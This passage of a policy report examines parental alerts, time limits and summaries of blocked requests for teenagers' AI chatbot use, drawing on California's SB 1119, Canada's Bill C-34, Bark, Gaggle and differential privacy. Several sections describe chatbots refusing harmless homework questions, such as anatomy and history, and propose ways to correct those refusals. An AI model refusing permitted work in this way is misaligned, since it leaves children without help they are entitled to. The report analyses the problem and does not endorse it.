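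### Controls and publication under Adam's Law

SB 1119 is much more specific about settings than about alerts. By default, a chatbot may not use a child's earlier conversations in later ones or send push notifications, and it must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these defaults, and parents must also be able to block access completely for a child under 16.

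If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, OpenAI will have to change several of its defaults in California. ChatGPT currently leaves saved memories on in most places and sets no time limit. Teenagers would also have less reason to unlink from a parent. Unlinking now removes the quiet hours the parent has set, but under the new law the strict defaults must remain whenever no parent is linked.

The publication duty is looser. A company that allows child users must publish a child safety policy with a "high-level description" of its default settings, its crisis protocol and how it responds when it detects certain harms. The law doesn't require examples, alert thresholds, expected delays or error rates. OpenAI's existing help page might satisfy much of the part about alerts.

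Independent auditors will be able to see more, because they must have access to the documents they reasonably need. These should include the detection rules that a company has good reason to keep private. The first audits are due by 1 January 2029. Companies must then post a high-level summary of each audit, but the full reports will stay confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, and these probably include the makers of many smaller companion apps.

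Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company broke the rules on crisis protocols, default settings or harmful replies. But if the company's published policy is vague or misleading, only public prosecutors can bring a case under this law. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 may also leave a temporary gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special protections for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual for California laws, but the main replacement duties don't begin until July.

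### Canada's bill sends the child to a person

Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone else. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. DLA Piper's account of the bill mentions no duty to alert a parent.

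This would help teenagers whose parents are dangerous or have never linked an account. But the user would still have to accept the referral, and a parent in the next room would not know about it. An abrupt interruption might also discourage a teenager who had just begun to describe how she felt, so it would need careful wording.

ILR Today's *Government of Canada introduces legislation*, a repost of the government's press release on Bill C-34, includes a duty for chatbots to be transparent about their "reporting thresholds in crisis situations", but this is not a clear promise that companies will publish what triggers an alert to parents. The official summary, Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, instead describes a duty to "implement emergency measures". The contents list published by the Parliament of Canada also refers to emergency measures and crisis intervention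 in the section on this duty. "Reporting" may also mean reporting to the police, a prominent issue in Canada since the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

The bill's digital safety plans are more promising. Companies would have to publish their risk assessments, the measures they had taken and an assessment of how well those measures worked. A company that chose to alert parents could include how often the alerts missed a crisis, although DLA Piper's account doesn't indicate that the bill would require this. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

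Much depends on regulations that don't exist yet. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. One MP had defended this by claiming that a bill covering everything would run to 1,500 pages. DLA Piper expected that all the provisions could take years to come into force, even if Parliament passed the bill quickly.

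The bill is still before the House of Commons heritage committee. On 5 December, one day of public testimony remained and amendments were due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Emily Laidlaw, of the University of Calgary, has asked the committee to list subjects that every safety plan must address, including addictive design and "interactive safeguards". The committee could add alerts to that list and require any company that sends them to publish what triggers them, how long they take and how often they fail.

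## Should parents choose which alerts they get?

Parents should be able to add alerts about some subjects, but not to turn off alerts about emergencies or request alerts about a child's beliefs or sexuality. ChatGPT and Meta AI don't currently let parents choose subjects. Bark's monitoring software for families does, and it covers some conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini.

Ersoz and colleagues suggested letting parents choose whether to get alerts about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations, instead of sending those alerts to all parents. This would also suit the parents interviewed by Driscoll and colleagues, who wanted controls that adapt to their own approach and their child's age. The main difficulty is that every subject a parent adds brings more false alarms.

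### Four things a parent could set

A parent could choose which categories of concern trigger an alert, the threshold for each, how much detail the alert contains, and when and how it arrives. Some of these choices affect the child far more than others. Switching from email to text messages reveals nothing new about her, but lowering a threshold could alert her parents to a passing remark.

| What a parent could set | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Bark |
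|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | No | No choice described | Yes, but alerts about suicide and predators always stay on |
| Threshold | No | No choice described | Yes: "All", "Severe" or "None", with fewer options for some categories |
| Level of detail | No; type of concern only | No choice described | No choice described; alerts include a snippet of the conversation |
| Channel | Email, text message or phone notification | No choice described | Email, text message, phone notification or all three |
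| Timing | No | No choice described | No choice described for alerts |

Bark's *How to adjust the sensitivity of alerts* marks these controls as a premium feature. The only settings for weapons and profanity are "All" and "None", because Bark treats a weapon as either present or absent. If a mother turns off weapons alerts because her son plays war games, she should still hear about a threat of immediate harm that mentions a weapon.

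Bark has monitored text chats with ChatGPT on Android phones and its own Bark Phone since February 2025, according to Bark (2025). It later added Gemini on computers that have its browser extension (*Gemini Monitoring for Families and Schools is Here*, 2026). So parents can already buy adjustable alerts for an AI assistant. But each alert includes a snippet of the conversation, so a parent who only wanted to choose categories also sees some of the child's words.

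ChatGPT's notification screen is much simpler. Make Tech Easier's *How to Set up Parental Controls in ChatGPT* shows a single entry, "Teen safety notifications", with switches for phone notifications, email and, in some regions, text messages. A parent can't keep the alerts about self-harm and decline those about violence. At launch, OpenAI let parents opt out of all alerts, which is the only choice about alerts that they would be better off without.

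Meta sets its alert thresholds itself, so parents can't adjust them, and it doesn't fully disclose what they are. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) says its older alerts about Instagram searches require "a few searches" for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. CBS News' *Instagram to alert parents when teens search for info on suicide* pointed out that Meta hadn't specified how many.

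### Is review better than a higher threshold?

Because serious danger is rare, most alerts could be false alarms if nobody reviewed them. A second set of invented figures shows how much human review or a higher threshold might help.

Suppose 1,000,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 2,000 of them are at serious risk in a given week. The detector catches 80% of those 2,000, which is 1,600 teenagers. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,000, which is 9,980. If every flag became an alert, parents would receive 11,580 alerts that week, and about 14% of them would be about a teenager at serious risk.

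If human reviewers kept 95% of the true flags and removed 90% of the false ones, parents would receive 1,520 true alerts and 998 false ones, so about 60% would be true. The reviewers would wrongly dismiss the flags for 80 at-risk teenagers, in addition to the 400 the detector had missed.

Review also delays the alert. A new case would arrive every 52 seconds, day and night. If each took ten minutes to read, the company would need about 50 full-time reviewers, and any shortage would leave urgent cases waiting.

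A parent who is tired of false alarms might prefer to raise the alert threshold. The table compares that with review, again using invented error rates.

| Design | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true | Teenagers at risk with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, no review (catches 90%, wrongly flags 3%) | 1,800 | 29,940 | 6% | 200 |
| Middle threshold, no review (catches 80%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,600 | 9,980 | 14% | 400 |
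| High threshold, no review (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 1,000 | 998 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Middle threshold, with review | 1,520 | 998 | 60% | 480 |

A high alert threshold gives parents as many false alarms as human review does, but it misses about twice as many teenagers at risk. Reviewers do better because they can read the surrounding conversation and see, for example, that a suicide note was written for a character in a play. Hiring more reviewers would therefore help most parents more than letting them adjust the threshold.

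A choice of threshold makes more sense for a parent who knows that her child's risk is high, such as a mother whose daughter is recovering from anorexia. If 100 out of 1,000 teenagers in the daughter's position were relapsing in a given week, parents would receive 80 true alerts and 9 false ones at the middle threshold. At the low threshold, they would receive 90 true alerts and 27 false ones, so 77% would still be true, compared with 6% for teenagers in general.

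In practice, the daughter probably talks about food more than most teenagers do, so her mother would get more false alarms than this.

### What more categories would cost

If a family turns on six alert categories that nobody reviews, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, the family would get about three false alarms a year. With only one such category, it would get about one every two years.

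Even at three alerts a year, most families would receive only false ones in most years, because they would have no real emergency. Some of those false alarms would start arguments. For example, a father who gets an alert about drugs may not believe his son when he says he was writing a health report.

Extra categories can also delay the most urgent alerts. If all one million families turned on six categories, the detector would produce about 60,000 false flags a week. If the same reviewers read every flag in order of arrival, a suicidal teenager's case would wait behind questions about fake IDs. Reviewers should read possible emergencies first.

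### What happened in schools

The best real-world figures come from American schools, many of which use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices. Almost half of American schoolchildren are monitored this way for signs of self-harm or suicide, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024), which cites a New York Times investigation.

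In Lawrence, Kansas, a program called Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, according to Lurye's (2025) Associated Press report, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

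Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district* counted nearly 190 alerts in the first few weeks, many of them outside school hours. The superintendent said staff were overwhelmed and hadn't had enough training. The district later adjusted Gaggle's settings to reduce false alerts, but Lurye doesn't report how much that helped or whether the software then missed more.

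False alarms affect some students more than others. In one year, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, roughly 10% of the district, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an Associated Press and Seattle Times investigation republished by Value the Markets. At the district's arts school, about one in four students were flagged. Staff there called one student to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

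Vancouver's total is about 0.2% of students a week across all subjects, so 1% a week for each category may be too pessimistic. But students probably confide less in school accounts than in private chats with an assistant, so the comparison is rough. The arts school's figure also suggests that an average can be misleading. If a million families averaged three false alarms a year, many might get none, while a teenager who writes horror stories might cause one a month.

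The number of alerts also varies widely between districts. The school safety program in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, or about 125 a year. The district has more than 100,000 students, over four times as many as Vancouver's. Polk's threshold for alerts may be stricter, or its count may include only the alerts that reached the safety program.

Those Polk alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric assessment, or about one for every seven alerts. Some may have saved a life. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such an assessment as traumatic. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that Gaggle had detected, and she spent the night in a cell. Alerts sent to parents are less likely to lead to hospitalisation or arrest, but a parent can also overreact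 to a sentence read out of context.

The software has found real emergencies too. Officials in Lawrence said it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. School staff and health care providers told RAND researchers about students at imminent risk of suicide whom the schools' other programs would have missed, according to K-12 Dive. A district might reasonably accept two false alarms for each real problem if some of those problems are that serious.

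None of these reports directly shows people ignoring alerts because there were too many. Meta believes that unnecessary alerts would make alerts less useful, but gives no figures. The parents surveyed by Burke and colleagues had received about 15 suicide alerts on average, and most still looked at the latest one promptly, but the survey left out parents who weren't worried by the alert. Parents may also be less patient with false alarms about swearing than about suicide.

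Companies could measure their own rates of false alerts. Lurye found that makers of school software keep these rates private, and the public knows the rate in Lawrence only because the district kept records. Advice to schools in District Administration includes tracking the outcomes of alerts and counting false positives. Norton already lets parents dispute an alert from its family software. OpenAI and Meta could ask parents a week after each alert whether the concern was real, then publish the totals. The totals would be only a rough guide, because some parents would wrongly report a false alert after their child had denied everything.

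### A minimum, some options and an upper limit

If every family gets the same fixed list of alerts, a teenager can know what her parents will be told, and outside testers have only one set of rules to check. But the list has to suit the average family, so it won't be tailored to one whose daughter is recovering from anorexia.

If parents had complete freedom to choose, they could turn off alerts they would later need. Suppose a father has received two false alarms about his son's bleak poetry. If he could turn off alerts about self-harm, he might do so, forget about it, and hear nothing the following year when the poems reflected a real risk that his son would hurt himself. Other parents would turn on every alert, leaving their children with almost no privacy.

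The best design has a fixed minimum for emergencies, optional categories above it, and an upper limit on what any parent can request. Bark has the first two parts, since parents can adjust many categories but not turn off alerts about suicide or predators. An AI company could divide the subjects like this:

| Part | What it might include | What the parent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | Suicide, serious self-harm, dangerous disordered eating, a credible plan to hurt someone | How the alert arrives |
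| Optional categories | Early signs of an eating disorder, drug use, a stranger asking for money or intimate pictures | Whether each is on, and a choice of two thresholds |
| Upper limit | No alerts about sexuality, gender, religion or politics; no keywords chosen by the parent; no quotations | Nothing |

The minimum would still need an exception for teenagers who aren't safe at home. Parents shouldn't be able to adjust its threshold, because the parent who most wants fewer self-harm alerts may be wrong about his child. The poet's father could instead mark an alert as a false alarm and add a note that his son writes poetry. The next reviewer would see the note but still have to judge the new conversation separately.

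A company should add an optional alert category only if parents could do something useful about the concern and the company has published how often the alerts are wrong. Parents could clearly do something useful about blackmail, and it would belong in the minimum set of alerts once the software could detect it reliably. Malware is a weaker candidate because many of the alerts would be about children who were curious about computer security.

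Parents shouldn't be able to ask for more detail in alerts. A worried parent would nearly always choose the most detailed version, so the option would gradually turn alerts into transcripts. Parents could reasonably ask for less detail, for example if a mother shares a tablet with her younger children and wants the notification to read "Please open ChatGPT" and the concern to appear only after she signs in.

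Parents should be able to add ways to receive emergency alerts, but they should have to keep at least one. Bark lets parents send alerts to a spouse or another relative too, and the same option in ChatGPT would help a parent who works nights. Parents could receive optional alerts once a day or once a week, since few of these alerts need an immediate response.

### Alerts about beliefs and identity

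Some parents would use optional categories to find out what their child believes or whom the child is attracted to. The parents Yu and colleagues interviewed worried about chatbots promoting values that conflicted with the family's beliefs about sexual identity, sexual behaviour and politics. Parents are entitled to teach their children those beliefs, and can ask what the chatbot says about them. An alert is different because it would reveal the child's private questions, perhaps before the child had decided what to think.

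School software shows how this can happen without anyone asking for it. Some programs have treated the words "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" as signs of risk, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022). Time describes reports that the software flagged LGBTQ+ students' searches disproportionately, and warns that the flags could reveal students' sexuality or gender to school officials. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* also warns that biased software may misjudge risk for particular groups of students.

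A company might flag LGBTQ+ terms to find teenagers who need help, because LGBTQ+ teenagers are at higher risk of suicide. But a boy who asks how to tell a friend he is gay hasn't shown any sign of danger. If the software flags his message and a reviewer approves the alert, his parents will receive a false alarm and want to know what he was talking about.

Even if parents can't choose "sexuality" as an alert category, alerts in a broader category such as "sexual content" or "relationships" could reveal a child's sexuality. An auditor could test for this by sending pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as a boy saying he has a crush on a girl in his class and a boy saying he has a crush on a boy in his class. If the second message leads to more alerts, the category reveals sexuality.

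### Most families will keep the default

Most parents will probably never open the alert settings, whatever options they contain. According to sources quoted by the Washington Post, only a single-digit percentage of parents who supervised a teenager on Instagram had changed any settings. If 5% of parents changed their alerts, the other 95% would get whatever the company had chosen, so the default matters more than the range of options.

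The fixed minimum should start on and the optional categories off. Bark, by contrast, advises parents using its software to start with "All" and switch to "Severe" if they get too many minor alerts. That helps parents see what the software can detect, but the first few weeks of alerts could reveal things about the child, and changing the setting later wouldn't undo that. Bark also warns that a stricter setting may produce false positives, while a more relaxed one may miss problems.

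Some parents who change the settings will have a good reason, such as a recent overdose, and others will want to control everything their child does. The company can't reliably tell them apart. But before a parent turns on a category, it can show them roughly how many alerts to expect in a year and how many are likely to be false. A parent who learns to expect about three alerts a year, most of them false, may decide to ask the child instead.

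### Settings that change with age

Bark lets parents choose different settings for each child and recommends changing them as the child grows up. This is sensible, but parents have to remember to do it. A father who turned on alerts about drugs when his daughter was 13 could easily still be getting them when she is 17.

The company could make each optional alert category expire after six months unless the parent renews it. From age 16, renewal could also require the teenager's agreement, except when a clinician has recommended closer attention. Neither rule would affect the fixed minimum set of alerts, which should last as long as the accounts are linked.

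### The child's part in the choice

Teenagers should be able to see which optional alerts are on, and should hear about a change before it takes effect. Meta did something similar with its Instagram alerts, telling both parents and teenagers in supervised accounts before the alerts launched. It also describes supervision as something parents and teenagers set up together, jointly deciding how much oversight there will be.

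New settings should apply only to later conversations, as they do with Bark. If a girl writes about drinking at a party in March and her parents first turn on alcohol alerts in April, they shouldn't get an alert about the March conversation.

Telling a child in advance which alerts her parents have turned on gives her time to hide things. If they turn on alerts about drugs, she may ask another assistant instead. This is usually acceptable for an optional category, because the required minimum alerts already cover urgent concerns, and the notice may start the conversation her parents wanted.

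Real negotiation will be harder. Yu and colleagues cite research in which the power difference between parents and teenagers made it hard to manage technology together, even when parents liked the idea. A teenager who can see a setting but can't question it hasn't been consulted. The company could let her reply to each proposed alert with a suggestion, such as "only if it's serious" or "for three months".

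On ChatGPT, teenagers already have some bargaining power, because OpenAI lets them unlink their accounts at any time. If a teenager unlinks because her parents turned on six categories of alerts, her parents lose the alerts about suicide along with the ones about drugs. Parents who want to keep the emergency alerts therefore have a good reason to agree on the optional ones with their child first.

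## Can parents be shown what was blocked without exposing the child?

An AI company could tell a parent that its assistant keeps refusing a child's homework questions, and this would reveal little else as long as the report never covers sensitive subjects. A full count of refusals by topic would be much harder to share without exposing the child, because statisticians usually protect people by combining their data with other people's, and a parent's report covers one child, whom the parent knows well.

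Ersoz and colleagues proposed summaries of "blocked-but-benign" requests so that parents could see when a safeguard is too strict and relax it. One parent told Driscoll and colleagues they would like "a weekly summary of certain keyword topics", but meant one covering everything the child asked, not only the refusals.

### From a refusal to a weekly report

Ersoz and colleagues don't specify how a summary would work. A simple version would need six steps, and each can fail.

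| Step | What the system would do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record the block | Note the date and which safeguard acted | A boy who rewords one question five times produces five blocks, while a vague half-answer may not count as one |
| Judge the request | Decide whether it was harmless | The judge may repeat the mistake that caused the block |
| Assign a topic | File the request under "anatomy homework", for example | A private worry about the child's own body may end up under homework |
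| Total by week | Add up the blocks in each topic | A small total can point to a single question |
| Show the parent | Send the report | The parent may read it as a list of things the child did wrong |
| Offer a setting | Suggest a change that would have let the questions through | No such setting may exist |

The system also has to keep each request long enough to judge it. Addae and colleagues recommend that children's chatbots delete the context of a conversation after each session, but accept that this can conflict with safety checks. A company could reduce the conflict by judging each block immediately and then keeping only the topic, the date and the safeguard.

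The hardest step is judging which refusals were mistakes, because the system has already got these requests wrong once. Suppose ChatGPT refuses 20 harmless homework questions in a week, then the same model reviews those refusals. If it classifies six as dangerous again, the parent sees only 14. The missing six are probably the ones that looked most like dangerous requests, so the report would leave out the worst misunderstandings. A different model that read the whole conversation might do better, and staff could check a random sample from many accounts. In their audit of ChatGPT, Ersoz and colleagues had established in advance which test questions were harmless, which nobody can do for a real child's questions.

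Mistaking a risky question for homework is more dangerous than the reverse. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes a fictional teenager who passes off a question about injuring herself as schoolwork. If a system classified her question as homework, it would report a blocked homework question and invite her mother to relax the safeguard that had just worked. Anything close to a subject on the alert list should therefore stay out of the summary, even if the child says it is for school.

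Some requests have no correct label, because parents disagree about them. In one exchange Driscoll and colleagues showed parents, a child asked about getting past a keyless lock and the chatbot refused. One parent thought the chatbot seemed broken because it refused without knowing the context. Another wanted it to tell the child that a locked door is locked for a reason.

### Fourteen blocks in a week

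Suppose ChatGPT blocks 14 harmless requests from a 15-year-old girl in one week: nine about anatomy homework, three for a history essay and two about being attracted to girls. The company hides any topic with fewer than three blocks, so her mother sees nine for anatomy, three for history and a total of 14. She can then work out that two blocks were hidden (14 − 9 − 3 = 2).

From the subtraction, she can tell that her daughter asked about something the report leaves out, but not what it was. If the report lists the topic with an asterisk in place of the number, she learns the topic too.

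School statistics have had the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Protecting Personally Identifiable Information in Aggregate Reporting* (2010), from the US National Center for Education Statistics, reviewed how states published test results. In 38 states, readers could recover hidden results from the totals and the other groups' results. In one of the report's examples, 82 pupils took a reading test and the school hid the results of the eight from low-income families. Subtracting the other 74 pupils' results from the totals showed that all eight had scored below "proficient".

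Percentages don't solve the problem either. If the mother sees 64% for anatomy and 21% for history, she can work out that the smallest total that fits both is 14 and do the same subtraction.

The standard remedy is to hide a second number too, which statisticians call secondary suppression (sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*). California's health agency advises reducing the detail first, then hiding at least two numbers in every row and column (CHHS's *Statistical Masking*). The table shows these and other methods applied to the girl's week.

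| Method | What her mother would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the small topic | Anatomy 9, history 3, total 14 | She can subtract |
| Hide history as well | Anatomy 9, total 14 | Five blocks remain, and she may already know about the three for history |
| Pool the small topics | Anatomy 9, other 5 | She can't tell that history essays are a problem |
| Use broader topics | Health and relationships 11, humanities 3 | She can't tell that most of the 11 were homework |
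| Report monthly, if every week is the same | Anatomy 36, history 12, attraction to girls 8 | The sensitive topic is now large enough to appear |
| Never count sensitive topics | Anatomy 9, history 3, total 12 | Harmless questions about those topics stay blocked |

Hiding the history count fails if the girl complained at dinner that ChatGPT had refused three questions for her essay, because her mother can subtract those three from the remaining five and learn that two other questions were blocked. Pooling history with the private questions under "other" works this week only because some history questions were blocked. In a week without a history essay, "other" would contain only the two private questions.

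Broader topics protect the girl's privacy better, because two questions among eleven don't stand out. But "Health and relationships 11" could worry her mother more than knowing what her daughter asked, and her mother can't tell from it which restrictions to relax.

Delaying the report makes it harder for a parent to connect a question to a particular evening, but it also gives small counts time to pass the cut-off. By the time the parent sees the report, the essay is probably finished, so relaxing the safeguard no longer helps with it. A seven-day total updated daily would be worse than a weekly or monthly report, because a parent who checked it each morning could see when a new block had appeared.

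The safest method is to report only on a short, published list of school subjects that is the same for every family. Sensitive topics then never appear in any line or total. But if the assistant keeps refusing a girl's harmless questions about her sexuality, the report won't help her. The company should fix those refusals without involving her parents.

### Why one child is harder to protect than a crowd

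NCES advises combining each student's data with enough other students' data to disguise it, and publishing nothing where that isn't possible. Most states set the minimum group size at ten students. The girl's report covers 14 blocks but only one student, so combining them doesn't disguise her data.

Her mother also knows far more than a stranger reading school statistics, such as when the biology test is, which friend has just come out and what her daughter was doing on Tuesday night. Even the line "anatomy 9" could reveal something if the biology class is studying plants.

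A company that wants to learn about its users in general has a much easier task. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to group similar conversations. A model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. *Urania* (2025) adds a mathematical guarantee of privacy to the same kind of analysis.

Companies could use such tools to find homework that their assistants refuse too often, and then correct the safeguard for everyone. That would do more good than asking parents to correct it one account at a time, especially if few of them change settings. Parents shouldn't have to unblock a diagram of the kidney, but their judgement is still useful where families differ, for example on how graphic a 13-year-old's history lesson should be.

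### Adding random noise

Urania guarantees differential privacy. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) explains that this lets readers of an analysis draw nearly the same conclusions about a person whether or not that person's data was included. It usually works by adding random noise to the results, so a true count of 9 might appear as 8 or 11.

The formal definition is in Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, draft guidance for the US standards institute:

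Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Here M is the program that produces the noisy report, D₁ and D₂ are datasets that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible reports. ε (epsilon) limits how much that person's data can change the chance of any result. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

A report on one child cannot satisfy this definition and still be useful. If D₁ contains the girl's questions and D₂ is empty, the two reports must look nearly the same, so her mother learns almost nothing from either.

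A weaker version protects each question instead of the whole person. The company could add Laplace noise, a common choice, to every topic's count. Suppose the mother already thinks there is a 10% chance that her daughter asked the two private questions and a 90% chance that she asked neither. The table shows how much noise this version takes and how far a report could raise the mother's suspicion.

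| ε for each report | Noise in 95% of cases | How the nine anatomy blocks might appear | Highest the 10% suspicion could rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 either way | 6 to 12 | 45% |
| 0.5 | Up to 6 either way | 3 to 15 | 23% |
| 0.1 | Up to 30 either way | Anything from 0 to 39, with negative results shown as 0 | 12% |

Near and Darais describe an ε of 1 or less as a conservative choice that gives strong privacy in most cases. In this family, an ε of 1 could still raise a faint suspicion to nearly an even chance. An ε of 0.5 hides the two questions better, but the report could easily show zero or eight history blocks instead of three, and at 0.1 the report is useless.

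Noise can also make the report show blocked questions that nobody asked. The company has to add noise to empty topics too, because otherwise a topic's appearance would show that the child had raised it. With an ε of 1, and each count rounded to a whole number, a topic with no blocks would show at least one in about 30% of weeks. With ten sensitive topics, at least one would show a false count almost every week. Such errors hardly matter in a table about thousands of people, but at home one could start an argument about something the girl never asked.

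Repeated reports also make habits harder to hide. A question asked once appears in only one weekly report, so later reports don't weaken its protection. But if the girl asks two private questions every week, her mother can average the reports, and the random errors gradually cancel out. With an ε of 1, the average after 16 weeks would usually be within 0.7 of the true figure of two, close enough to distinguish it easily from zero.

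Near and Darais explain that the privacy losses from repeated analyses add up, and that a limit that resets every month doesn't protect something that happens every month. To keep the total privacy loss (ε) at 1 over a 36-week school year, the company would have to shift each weekly count of blocks by a random amount, up to about 108 in either direction.

A parent who knows the child's habits may learn even more. *Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations* (2017) analyses the privacy lost to readers who know how a person's data at different times are related. For example, a mother who knows that her daughter tends to worry about one thing for weeks can use each report to interpret the next. Differential privacy is therefore poorly suited to a report about a single child, though it works well for a company studying all its users.

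### Does the parent have anything to adjust?

The proposal assumes that a parent who learns about a strict safeguard can relax it. In ChatGPT, the closest setting is a single switch, "Reduce sensitive content", and OpenAI doesn't list anatomy homework among the things it affects. If a different safeguard blocked the nine questions, the girl's mother could turn the switch off and remove the extra protection, but ChatGPT would still refuse to explain the reproductive system. The report should suggest changing a setting only when that setting caused the block.

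Meta has a similar gap, because its time limits and scheduled breaks can't make an answer about anatomy any better.

A report on harmless blocks also shows only a safeguard's mistakes. Suppose that in the same week the safeguard stopped 30 requests for violent roleplay. The mother would see only the 12 refused school questions, conclude that the safeguard was a nuisance and turn it off. Listing the 30 roleplay requests would correct that impression but expose her daughter. The company could instead publish results from its own tests, showing how many harmless homework questions turning the safeguard off would unblock and how many unsuitable answers it would let through.

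A parent who has only one switch to consider doesn't need counts by topic. If she were told that ChatGPT had recently refused several questions that looked like schoolwork, she would know enough to ask her daughter about them.

Telling parents the topic of what was blocked is useful when they can change the settings for that topic alone. For example, a company could let parents turn on "Allow detailed anatomy for schoolwork" for two weeks without changing the limits on violence and dieting. Findings by Driscoll and colleagues give some support for focusing on these settings. The replies parents wanted from the chatbot varied with the situation much more than the information they wanted about their child, so the researchers suggest that tailoring the replies may matter more than tailoring the information.

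### Letting the child see it first

The girl knows which questions were for homework, so she can correct the report better than any classifier. She could receive a draft on Friday, two days before her mother gets the report. She might move a question to the right topic, add "biology test on Thursday" or remove a line. If she removes a line, the total should be recalculated without it, or her mother could again subtract and see that something is missing.

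Some teenagers would remove everything from the summary. That is acceptable because the summary exists only to correct a safeguard that is too strict, so a teenager who deletes it mostly loses a chance to get better answers. The greater risk is that a parent insists on seeing the draft too, which the company can't prevent.

Driscoll and colleagues propose that families agree on who sees what, why and for how long, and be able to revise the agreement. Software may help them start. *YouthCare* (2025) tested a video filter that parents and teenagers set up together, with a chatbot passing on each side's wishes. Most participants felt that the chatbot helped them move towards agreement, and one teenager preferred it to talking face to face, but reaching consensus was still difficult. Choosing videos is less personal than reviewing a child's private questions, so the same approach might work less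 well for AI assistants.

A button beside each refusal would be simpler than a weekly report. If ChatGPT refused a question about the kidney, the girl could press "This was for school" and choose whether to send the question to her mother, to OpenAI or to both. Her mother would see only what she chose to share, and OpenAI would get a mistake to fix. Some children would be too embarrassed to press the button, and others would use it to get around a sensible refusal, so pressing it should request a review, not automatically unlock the answer.

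### Has anyone tested such a summary?

No published trial appears to have tested whether summaries of blocked requests help parents adjust settings better, and no working prototype for AI assistants seems to exist. Ersoz and colleagues leave the testing to future research. Addae and colleagues describe a tutor for children under 13 whose parents would see discussion topics and safety alerts instead of transcripts, but they use it to illustrate their design principles, and no family has used it. Meta's topic list is available to families, but it doesn't separate refused questions from answered ones.

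A trial could randomly assign families with linked accounts to receive the summary or nothing. If 5% of parents normally changed a relevant setting and the summary raised that to 10%, researchers would need about 430 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

More changes wouldn't necessarily mean better settings, so researchers could copy each family's final settings to a test account and ask it the same harmless and unsuitable questions. The summary would have worked if the assistant refused fewer of the harmless questions without answering more of the unsuitable ones. Researchers should also ask the teenagers, in private, whether they had stopped asking the assistant about anything. A third group could get only the "This was for school" button. If the button reduced refusals of harmless questions as much as the summary did, companies would have little reason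 to send parents a weekly summary.
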